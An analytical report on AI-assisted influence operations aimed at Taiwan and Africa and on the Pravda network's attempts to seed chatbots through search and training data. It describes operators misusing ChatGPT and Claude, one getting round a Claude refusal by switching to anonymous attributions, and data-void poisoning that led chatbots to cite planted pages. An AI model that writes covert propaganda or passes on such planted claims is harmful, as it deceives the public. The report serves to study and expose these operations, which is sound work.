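In Taiwan, the converted word for "quality" usually means mass, and the one for "potato" can mean peanut. A complaint about the quality of potatoes might therefore read as one about the mass of peanuts. A capable model can rewrite the whole sentence using the words in the last column.

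In an invented example, a mainland word appears in 30% of posts by mainland operators and 3% of posts by real Taiwanese, some of whom pick up such words from Chinese apps. Finding the word in a post multiplies by ten the odds that a mainland operator wrote it. If using language models lowers the operators' rate to 3%, finding the word no longer changes the odds.

A model company can still see what language an operator writes instructions in. In February 2026 OpenAI described users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their requests in Simplified characters, although Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were in mainland China. The script is a useful clue, but only the company can see it, and nobody can if the operator runs an open-weight model.

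*Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026), a NewsGuard investigation, found 294 accounts on Meta's platform Threads that posed as women in Taiwan looking for husbands. They wrote in Traditional characters, but local knowledge was harder to fake, and one account called Hsinchu rice noodles, a savoury dish, "sour and sweet". Most of the accounts that disclosed a location were in China. About 40% of the accounts had usernames in the same format, an animal and a long number, as those of a network that had attacked the DPP in February.

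Lin also reported that the accounts posted mainly between 9 am and 7 pm Beijing time, with a break at noon, and took this as a sign that they were run from an office in China. This is weak evidence, because an office in Taipei, which is in the same time zone, could keep the same hours.

By 24 June the accounts had posted nothing political, and NewsGuard could not definitively link them to the Chinese government. They may have been an ordinary romance scam. But a political operation would have a precedent. Before Taiwan's recall votes in 2025, Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites, all posting the same slogan against the DPP's camp. Lin found AI-generated profile pictures on Threads but did not show that a model wrote the text. Seventy of the Threads accounts posted identical dating profiles, which someone could have copied and pasted.

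### What OpenAI saw

The clearest case of machine-written text about Taiwan appears in OpenAI's June 2025 report. The company had closed ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that were producing social media posts in bulk. One target was *Reversed Front*, a Taiwan-themed video and board game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators used ChatGPT to write dozens of critical comments about the game in Chinese, then a long article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash. They posted the article on an online forum. OpenAI named the operation "Sneer Review" after this episode.

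One user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this. The operators had ChatGPT write a performance review that listed the platforms they had targeted and the steps for maintaining accounts. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour online closely matched this description.

OpenAI put Sneer Review at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, if the likes and views were real. It had reason to doubt them, because it had seen the operators generate 220 comments for one of the network's TikTok videos, about a Pakistani activist, and TikTok displayed 199 comments under that video. The company gives no audience figures for the article about the game. It also doesn't say which script the comments about the game were in, so it is unclear whether the operators were addressing Taiwanese players or Chinese speakers elsewhere.

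OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the users behind the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for some of the output in Traditional Chinese, for Taiwanese audiences. The campaign accused the United States of betraying its allies for profit, an argument with obvious uses in Taiwan, which depends on American support. But Taiwan was a minor target, since most of the output was in English. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 1.

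OpenAI's February 2026 report also covers a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations". In one, the user claimed that operators had harassed a pro-Taiwan account on X by posting hostile comments from more than 50 fake accounts, sending terrorist images by direct message and filing false complaints with the platform. The targeted account was still active on 30 November 2025.

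In this case OpenAI saw only a description of the work. The related material it found online did not appear to come from ChatGPT. OpenAI could not confirm the user's claim that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. If the claim is true, an American company may see documents about such an operation but not the posts it produces.

The user also recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. People seldom understate their results when reporting to their superiors, so this figure is more believable than most.

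### The GoLaxy documents

Outsiders rarely see how Chinese firms use models on their own machines, but a leak in 2025 gave a partial view of one Beijing company, GoLaxy. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents that September. The New York Times, whose reporters reviewed the documents, reported that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them (*China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare*, 2025).

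In the documents, GoLaxy describes a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The system was supposed to collect posts and articles, use them to build profiles of individuals, find arguments that Beijing would want to support or counter, and produce suitable replies quickly. GoLaxy claimed it could already do this and had "produced certain political effects".

GoLaxy was gathering 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat and had collected four million posts from X. It had collected only 10,000 from Facebook, a small number for a firm interested in Taiwan, where Facebook is a main channel for political argument. According to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026), the data also included 23 million Taiwanese household registration records, about one for every person on the island. Such records could help an operator choose targets, but having them does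 not show that GoLaxy used them for that.

The most specific evidence about Taiwan dates from December 2023, a month before a presidential election, when GoLaxy recommended messages that it or others could push to exploit divisions in Taiwanese public opinion. The recommendations show that the company was planning for an influence campaign. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy ever used its GoPro system to write and distribute propaganda automatically, whether the system worked as described, or how effective any campaign in Taiwan had been.

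Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who analysed the documents, called AI-driven propaganda "operational" in an essay for the newspaper. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" sophisticated AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents support this only if GoLaxy described its own work accurately, and it has good reason to exaggerate because it sells propaganda systems.

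Another problem is that most of the documents with dates are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the best current Chinese models existed. The evidence that GoLaxy has begun using DeepSeek comes from its public website rather than from the documents.

GoLaxy denied building a "bot network" or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation" and described itself as an independent business with no government affiliation. That last claim is hard to believe, because GoLaxy's website named the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, as its founder, and the company began deleting references to its national security work after reporters contacted it. Former American officials also said that US spy agencies had confirmed its work for Chinese intelligence. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, are more cautious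 and write only that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. Even a proven link to the state would not show that Taiwanese voters read anything GoPro produced.

### The network Meta removed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can see where an account's operators are and how they pay for advertisements, but it knows less about how they write. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published on 11 March, describes a network from China aimed at Taiwan. The company removed 154 Facebook accounts, 23 pages and one Instagram account. About 93,000 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and the operators had spent around $15,000 on advertisements.

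The operators of pages such as "Taiwan Gossip Net" claimed to be Taiwanese volunteers. They wrote in Traditional characters and routed their traffic through Taiwanese internet addresses, but paid for some advertisements in Chinese yuan. They also ran websites and an Android app, and used the pages and websites to invite anonymous complaints about public affairs in Taiwan. Any real Taiwanese who responded would have given the operators text in the right vocabulary, with local detail that a model might get wrong.

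Meta does not mention AI-written text in this case. It probably would have if it had noticed any, because the same report describes Russian and Pakistani networks that used generative AI. Tech Policy Press' *China's disinformation operations in Taiwan are changing with AI* also concludes that the network appears to have relied on manual coordination, though neither source rules out the use of a language model.

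Meta's other reports are inconclusive. Its *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) covers an earlier Chinese network aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Some of the network's profile photos were probably AI-generated, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. By September 2026, Meta was finding generative AI in every influence network it reported, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), but some of those networks used AI only for profile pictures, and none came from China.

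### The National Security Bureau's counts

Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, publishes much larger numbers. It counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024 (Taipei Times, 2026). ANI's *Taiwan's top intelligence agency says China using fake news sites, bot networks* reports that the bureau also found more than 2.3 million messages in 2025. The table also uses figures from April reports in the Taipei Times (2025, 2026).

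| Period | Accounts | Messages | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 to early April | 3,600 | 510,000 | Taipei Times |
| All of 2025 | 45,590 | 2.31 million | Taipei Times; ANI |
| Reported in early April 2026 | 13,000 | 860,000 | Taipei Times |
| January to September 2026 | Not given | Over 2.5 million | Lee |

The bureau told lawmakers in October 2026 that the number of messages had risen by 48% from the same nine months of 2025, and accused Beijing of trying to influence the local elections that November. The timing of the increase does not fit that accusation well. If the April figure covers January to March, the bureau found about 287,000 messages a month in that period and about 273,000 a month from April to September. That would mean most of the increase had happened by spring, and the count did not climb over the summer as the vote approached.

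The total number of accounts grew almost thirteenfold between April and December 2025, while the number of messages grew less than fivefold. The bureau may have changed how it searched for accounts or what it counted as one.

Tsai Ming-yen, director-general of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in May 2026 that one way the bureau identifies suspicious accounts is by their lack of normal friend connections or mutual followers, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The bureau had identified nearly 100 groups of such accounts, which posted more than 9,000 messages after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The messages promised that unification would bring peace and cast doubt on American support. A lack of friends is a reasonable sign that an account is fake, but it does not show who runs it. The messages don't show this either, since many real Taiwanese also doubt American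 support.

The bureau also calls the messages "disputed" or "controversial", which is a broader category than false messages, so ANI overstates what the bureau counted when it calls them disinformation.

The bureau has intelligence sources that outside researchers lack, so its figures deserve some weight. But it also has an interest in them, because it serves a DPP president, William Lai, whom some of the material attacks, and because a growing threat helps justify its work.

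In April the bureau said that generative AI had produced the disputed messages. In its October report, it mentioned AI-generated videos and accused China of using AI to gather information on candidates and polls. Lee's account of that report gives no example of a machine-written post and doesn't explain how the bureau recognises one. The bureau may be right about AI, but these claims are not enough to estimate how much of the text a model wrote.

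### The 2026 elections and material from inside Taiwan

Police figures from the campaign suggest that some of the disinformation came from within Taiwan. By 16 November, twelve days before the vote, police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and referred 145 of them (58%), involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, for further investigation (Chew, 2026, *Tackling doubt and distrust*, *The Straits Times*). Some of the suspects may have been repeating Chinese material or working for Chinese clients, and the remaining cases were not necessarily foreign. Kuo Shih-chieh, a senior police official, said the origin was hard to determine because the people responsible hid their locations.

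The cases included smears, invented polls, impersonation and false voting information. Police warned that some of the content used AI-generated audio and video, but they did not report finding text written by a model.

One dispute was over posters on Facebook fan pages praising Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, whom Beijing had sanctioned. A city councillor from a rival party implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them, but they could also have been made by enthusiastic supporters or by an operator who wanted Shen's popularity to look fake. Good Taiwanese Mandarin in the posters would not show which explanation was correct.

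Chinese state media can avoid the language problem by quoting Taiwanese people. Reuters and IORG, a research group in Taipei, found that the outlets increasingly amplified Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and politicians linked to the KMT. The critics wrote or spoke the words themselves and may sincerely believe them. Lee describes the amplification as part of an information war, but the original criticism is ordinary domestic politics. Counting every copy would make that criticism look foreign.

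Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents to a survey by National Taiwan University researchers believed scam groups were now the main producers of false information. The survey measures what people believe, and they may recognise a fraudulent investment offer more easily than a political post by someone posing as a neighbour.

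The DPP did well on 28 November despite any interference by Beijing. It went from five to ten of the 22 cities and counties and won 48.0% of the vote to the KMT's 46.9%, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026), although Shen lost in Taipei. Wu found that local concerns mattered more than relations with China, so the result is a poor test of the effect of Chinese propaganda. In Yunlin County, the DPP's candidate won by 173 votes, pending a recount. Propaganda could have shifted that many votes in either direction, as could almost any other factor.

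## A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had removed the Claude account of a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced material every day for Radio Lengo Songo (98.9 FM). The operator could use a station that was already on the air, whereas Chinese operators who pose as Taiwanese usually have to build their own audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, has mercenaries in the country, and a company linked to it mines gold and diamonds there and pays for local media.

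### From talking points to broadcast

The operator chose the topics and supplied the talking points, which favoured Russia and attacked France. Claude turned them into briefings, scripts, graphics and posts. The operator told it to avoid the formatting habits that give away machine-written text, and most of the results read like the work of a Central African journalist. The station broadcast the material, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it. Most of the sample Anthropic examined supported Wagner and the Central African government, or attacked France and the domestic opposition.

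The operator reused templates and standing instructions, which Anthropic took as a sign that most of the planning happened before anyone used Claude. The operator also exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style.

Some of the material also went to the national broadcaster. According to Anthropic, the operators traded airtime for places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists run by Rossiya Segodnya, the Russian state company that owns Sputnik. Presumably the broadcaster provided the airtime and its journalists got the training. Listeners would have taken the Russian material for ordinary national programming.

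### The links to Wagner and Russian intelligence

Anthropic links the operator to Politology, which it describes as the influence branch of Wagner and of Africa Corps, the Russian defence ministry's force in Africa. It believes that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took over Politology in late 2023, and that the operator was Politology's media coordinator in Bangui. It also found coordination with RT, TASS, Sputnik Afrique and the Russian House, officially a cultural centre.

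Much of this agrees with All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), an investigation based on 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents. It dates the SVR's takeover to December 2023 and reports that Wagner created and funded Lengo Songo in 2017. It also names a Politology media manager in Bangui, but Anthropic does not name its user, so nothing published establishes that the two are the same person.

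The two accounts are not fully independent. All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that started its inquiry, and Anthropic relied on the group for the station's history. But each had evidence the other lacked. Anthropic could read the operator's requests, and All Eyes on Wagner had Politology's budgets. Anthropic is the only source on AI and the airtime trade, which the group's investigation does not cover.

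European officials had already tied the station to Wagner. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2020/1999 concerning restrictive measures* (2023) lists it as "Lengo Sengo" and names Lobaye Invest as its funder. Lobaye Invest is a mining company linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, then Wagner's leader. DW's *EU sanctions Russian Wagner Group for African operations* also lists the station among the sanctions' targets. The Council dates the station's registration to November 2018, though a station can start work before it registers.

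The Council also identified Dimitri Sytii, the director of the Russian House, as being in charge of Wagner's influence policy in the country. Sytii told DW that he was above all a "cultural ambassador for Russia". In August 2026, Africa Intelligence's *Moscow drives recruitment for drone production* still described the House as run by Wagner and reported that it was selecting young Central African women to work in Russian drone factories. If these accounts are right, Politology passed to the SVR while Wagner kept the House, and the two continued to work together.

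### Contracts, scores and dismissals

Many of the operators' requests to Claude were about managing staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the Central African president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also wrote job descriptions, a scoring system for articles and a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes. The operators used the scoring system to rate staff articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire.

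Claude pointed out that part of the scoring was political. The operator gave that part a neutral label and continued, but the label did not change what was rewarded. Suppose an article can earn 40 points for accuracy, 30 for style and 30 for supporting Russia, with the last criterion labelled "editorial consistency". A careful reporter who ignores Russia might score 38 + 28 + 0 = 66, while a careless one who supports Russia scores 20 + 20 + 30 = 70.

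Politology managed local journalists before it had a language model. In Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*, Ephrem Yalike, a journalist who had worked for the organisation, described intermediaries, cash payments and brutal intimidation. Scoring is gentler than those methods, and it lets one foreign manager check whether a whole newsroom is following the editorial line. Anthropic does not report whether anyone lost a job because of Claude's advice.

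Yalike fled the country and told reporters what he knew. An operator who gives such work to a hosted model has fewer employees who might talk to reporters, but the model's maker can read the requests. This operator faced both risks because the station still employed people.

The operator also drafted statements for spokespeople at the Russian House and prepared material for the Central African president's spokesperson. Anthropic does not show that the president's spokesperson used any of it. The operator regularly tracked opposition politicians and updated the information on them. This operator's documents could be used against reporters and politicians, whereas Chinese operators had used ChatGPT to review their own network's performance.

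### Forged documents and a refusal

The operator also forged government documents, including communications from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence. Anthropic says they were "built from original design files", which may mean that the operator had the ministries' own templates. It doesn't say how much of this work Claude did or whether the forgeries circulated.

Claude refused outright one request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the same people still appeared in the text. The refusal may have protected nobody, since anyone can add a name to a finished script by hand.

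An earlier case shows how dangerous such an accusation could be. On 26 May 2024, armed Wagner men seized Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, in the town of Zemio. Three days later Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph under a headline calling him an American spy. The story came too late to have caused his capture, but it helped make him a public enemy. Figueira told All Eyes on Wagner that he had been beaten and threatened with death. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison, and he was freed the following April on humanitarian grounds.

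There is no evidence that a model wrote any of the Figueira coverage. The leaked documents indicate that Politology paid $22,750 for 39 articles about him in African media, or about $580 each. That is over a thousand times Musser's estimate for a post from a Russian troll farm. An article takes longer to write than a post, but Politology presumably spent most of the difference on getting the articles published, so it would have saved little even if a model had written them for free.

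### Why Anthropic rated it Category Four

Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases on the Breakout Scale. Only this one reached Category Four, while three were in Category Three, three in Category Two and one in Category One. Most of the others depended on new websites or fake accounts that had to attract readers, whereas Lengo Songo already had a transmitter and presumably regular listeners. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came through state media outlets, a category in which it includes FM radio.

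The rating is debatable, because Category Four is for uncritical coverage in mainstream media, and an operation's own station hardly qualifies. Anthropic put an Iranian opposition network in Category Two even though it had its own television and shortwave radio, so the higher rating for the Central African case depends on the other outlets that carried the material.

Some of those outlets may belong to the same network. All Eyes on Wagner found that one of them, Eclipse d'Afrique, operated from Lengo Songo's premises, and that most of the coverage of Figueira came from media with known ties to Wagner. Material reaching the national broadcaster would be better evidence for Category Four, but only Anthropic reports that it did.

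Nobody has published listener figures for Lengo Songo. Politology claims in its documents that one campaign of 20 publications reached 2.6 to 2.7 million unique users, but that campaign was not specifically about radio, and Politology had a strong incentive to impress its funders. Lengo Songo also competes with the independent station Radio Ndeke Luka. Fondation Hirondelle (2026), which supports Radio Ndeke Luka, quotes a market trader who had resolved to check information before sharing it.

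### What radio hides

Researchers studying Telegram comments in occupied Ukraine could compare wording, posting times and account names. For a radio broadcast, somebody has to record and transcribe it before similar comparisons are possible. Transcription software is likely to perform poorly on Sango, which has little text to train on. A presenter may also reword a script or translate it from French while reading.

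Recordings would be useful if the model's maker shared the original scripts. If software transcribes four words in five correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of transcribing a run of eight words correctly. A 200-word script contains 25 separate runs of that length, so about four should be transcribed correctly, enough to recognise the script. There would be no matching runs if the presenter had translated the script into Sango.

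Anthropic cannot do this alone because it cannot follow an operation after the material goes live. It does not report matching any script to a Lengo Songo broadcast.

A radio station is easy to find because it has a frequency and an address, and somebody has to pay for it. The EU had sanctioned Lengo Songo more than three years before Anthropic's report, but the station kept broadcasting. Outsiders could not see who wrote its scripts. Closing the Claude account left the transmitter in place, and the operator could turn to another model or to the station's own staff. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that a Central African opposition platform demanded an investigation in response to the revelations.

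### Other Russian operations aimed at Africa

Russian operators without a station have had more trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes accounts that probably belonged to a Russian marketing company. Their users gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and had it write video scripts and translate them into French. A newsreader generated with another company's tools presented some of them on YouTube and TikTok, praising Russia's role in Africa and criticising France and the United States. The operation also produced English material against Ukraine.

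One French caption read "ces" where ChatGPT's translation had correctly used "ses". The two words sound alike, so OpenAI inferred that the caption was transcribed from the audio and that nobody with good French had proofread it.

OpenAI placed Stop News in Category 3 in 2024, largely because several British websites appeared to be its partners. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI lowered Stop News to Category 2.

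An operation OpenAI called "No Bell" did better by getting its articles into existing news outlets. The user, probably in Russia, wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's instructions, which were in Russian. Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola published some of the posts. Longer articles appeared on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen.

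OpenAI found 53 articles under that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. His photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Politology had used a similar invented character, a "geopolitical analyst" called Sylvain Nguema, to publish material from Figueira's phone. A model can write articles for such a character on almost any subject. Godsin's articles included pieces on a German arms manufacturer in South Africa and Russia's presence in the Central African Republic.

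The users of the Rybar accounts that OpenAI closed in the same period were planning campaigns in Africa as well as writing posts. One user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team and translate a list of services, including a bilingual "investigative journalism" site about Africa. The same user also made requests about the Democratic Republic of Congo, elections in Burundi and Cameroon, and ways to inflame protests in Madagascar. The most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. According to the leaked documents, Politology spent about $1.5 million on influence in the Central African Republic in the first ten months of 2024, three times as much per month. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched Rybar's proposals, which may never have found a buyer.

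| Operation | Language of African material | Evidence of reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Lengo Songo | Not reported | Daily FM broadcasts; no listener figures | 4 |
| Stop News | French | About 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos; 172 followers on its main X account | 2 |
| No Bell | English in the published examples | Articles on African news sites; about 3,000 followers for one Facebook page | Low 4 |
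| Rybar | Plans in English | No matching activity found in Africa | High 3, for its output worldwide |
| Sputnik Africa desk | Not reported | One post on X matching Claude's text exactly | Not rated |

Rybar's posts outside Africa provide the clearest comparison of how text and audience affect views. A user generated seven tweets with a single request, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Because all six came from the same request, OpenAI concluded that the accounts' followings probably mattered more than the text.

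It is less clear how much other Russian activity in Africa uses language models. Viginum suspects that Russian intelligence services unofficially manage African Initiative, which publishes in several languages and calls itself an independent news agency. According to The Brussels Times' *French agency denounces Russian disinformation initiative in Africa*, African Initiative drew little attention despite its elaborate structure. In October 2026, France's foreign minister cited another Viginum report when he accused Russia of trying to manipulate opinion in Cameroon and Congo. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), an article from a Brazzaville newspaper, cautions that criticism of France is not automatically a Russian operation, and neither it nor the Brussels Times article mentions AI.

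## The Pravda network and what chatbots repeat

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that copy Russian material and machine-translate it into dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year, though hardly anyone reads them. Some researchers think its operators want chatbots to pass the material on to people who would never visit the sites. Chatbots have repeated some of its claims, but estimates of how often range from 5% to 33% of answers, depending on what the researchers asked and how they scored the replies.

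### Millions of articles and few readers

The French agency Viginum identified the network in February 2024 and called it Portal Kombat. According to Viginum, the administrator is TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by web developer Yevgeny Shevchenko. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. About 40 were in Russian and named after Ukrainian cities and regions, about 70 targeted Europe, and about 30 targeted countries elsewhere, including Taiwan, Niger and Burkina Faso. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard audit, reported nearly 300 active sites by May 2026.

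The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Software translates it, so one Russian post can become dozens of foreign articles. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard's figure for 2025 is 6.3 million.

False claims can account for only a small share of those 6.3 million articles, although NewsGuard describes the articles as repeating 115 such claims. If 300 sites had each published every claim once, that would make 34,500 articles, or about 0.5% of the total. Most of the rest is presumably routine news with a Russian slant.

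The English-language site Pravda-en.com averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the operators were publishing for the software that gathers text for large language models (LLMs), and called the tactic "LLM grooming". EUvsDisinfo also describes it as a deliberate Russian strategy.

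The evidence that the Pravda network is meant to influence chatbots is mostly circumstantial. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard offers no evidence that Dougan runs the Pravda sites. The millions of unread articles might also come from a contractor who is paid for volume and gives chatbots little thought.

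### Training data and live search

Pravda articles could affect a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, so an article copied many times might slightly change what a model writes. That effect would take months to appear, and the answers would not link to the article. Chatbots can also search the web when someone asks a question and write an answer from the pages they find. An article can then affect answers within hours, and the chatbot usually cites it.

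Propaganda gets into training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages. The developers blocked web domains linked to propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian material in their Russian text. They sorted this text into 200 topics and discarded those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, no doubt including some honest reporting about the war. The developers did not test whether the propaganda would have changed the model's answers, or say how much of it came from Pravda sites.

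A study in *Nature*, summarised in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with similar patterns for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of the press in a language can apparently influence models, but the Pravda network accounts for a far smaller share of the text in any major language.

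The evidence for live search is more direct, because the links are visible. In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers. For an experiment reported in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found 56 data voids, questions on which few reliable pages exist, and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro related questions. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers. When a chatbot used or cited the page's content, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time.

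The questions included terms from the planted page, so the 31% figure applies to people who have already heard a claim and look it up. It doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda to someone asking about something else. The result also shows that one page can be enough, so it is less clear that millions are needed.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three kinds of prompt for each claim: an "innocent" question about whether the claim was true, a "leading" question that assumed it was, and a "malign" prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. NewsGuard counted a repeated claim as misinformation even if the chatbot urged caution.

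Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

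All 13 questions were worded neutrally, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" A third of NewsGuard's prompts were requests for propaganda. Those prompts test whether a model refuses to write falsehoods, not whether it misleads someone who wants to know what happened.

NewsGuard did not publish separate rates for innocent, leading and malign prompts. Its overall rate of 33.55% comes to 151 false answers, and 150 of the prompts were malign, so nearly all the false answers could have come from malign prompts. NewsGuard's published examples include ten false answers to innocent or leading questions. The rate for ordinary users was therefore somewhere between 3% (10 of the 300 innocent and leading prompts) and 50% (151 of 300), which is too wide a range to support a conclusion.

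NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts on the grounds that real people use chatbots in these ways. They do, but few are propagandists, so making a third of the prompts malign seems far too many for an estimate of what the public sees.

The wording matters even among ordinary questions. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted the false premise, although Donald Trump's social network was never available in Ukraine. When Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site. But wording cannot explain every difference between the two studies. Both teams asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated the claim and cited Pravda, whereas only Grok-2 cited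 Pravda in the later study by Alyukov and colleagues.

Timing probably explains part of that gap. NewsGuard published its debunks of both claims on 6 March, almost seven weeks before the second team asked about them. NewsGuard argues that later replications will find better answers because chatbots can cite new debunks. In an informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed the same two claims that November, which fits this explanation.

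*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the *Misinformation Review* study, lists the links for each question. The three questions about well-known claims produced none. Five questions about obscure stories produced 20, and five taken from NewsGuard produced the other 14. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times it was asked whether NATO had bases and mercenaries in Odesa. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network when they can find little else, and that a successful grooming campaign would have affected answers on well-known subjects too.

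This is good evidence that data voids matter, but it covers only two of the four chatbots. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links and Grok-2 the other six. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Only four of the false answers relied on a Pravda link. The other 17 could have come from different websites, from training or from guesswork. The researchers doubt that the chatbots invented answers, partly because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but they say they cannot rule it out.

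The two explanations are also compatible, since grooming is deliberate and a data void makes it easier. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other, and Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes both deliberate and accidental cases. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies everything. But copying everything takes little effort, and it also fills the gaps on obscure topics.

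NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* promotes the company's own data as a way to stop chatbots from repeating false claims. The company has since announced NewsGuard AI, a product that competes with the chatbots it audits. This is a reason to prefer audits that publish all their questions, though it does not make NewsGuard's examples wrong.

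### The audits of 2026

In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude, which had been among the best performers in NewsGuard's earlier audits, on ten recent Russian claims. Claude repeated a false claim in three of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts, and in two of ten answers to malign ones. It cited RT and three Pravda sites. On ten claims from Iran and its supporters, it repeated a false claim in four of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts, and in none of its answers to malign ones.

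The numbers are too small to show the sharp increase that NewsGuard described. Three failures in 20 answers are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Across all three prompt styles, Claude gave false information in three of 45 answers in May 2025 and five of 30 this time, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had not answered NewsGuard's questions about the findings when the article appeared.

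In one example, Claude stated that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally after medical treatment. *Le Point* had published no such report. The claim came from a video with a forged logo, and Claude cited a Pravda site instead of the magazine's.

Marc Faddoul, director of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that publicity about the Pravda network may have made the problem worse. Search engines treat links as a sign of importance, so articles that link to Pravda sites to expose them could raise those sites' ranking.

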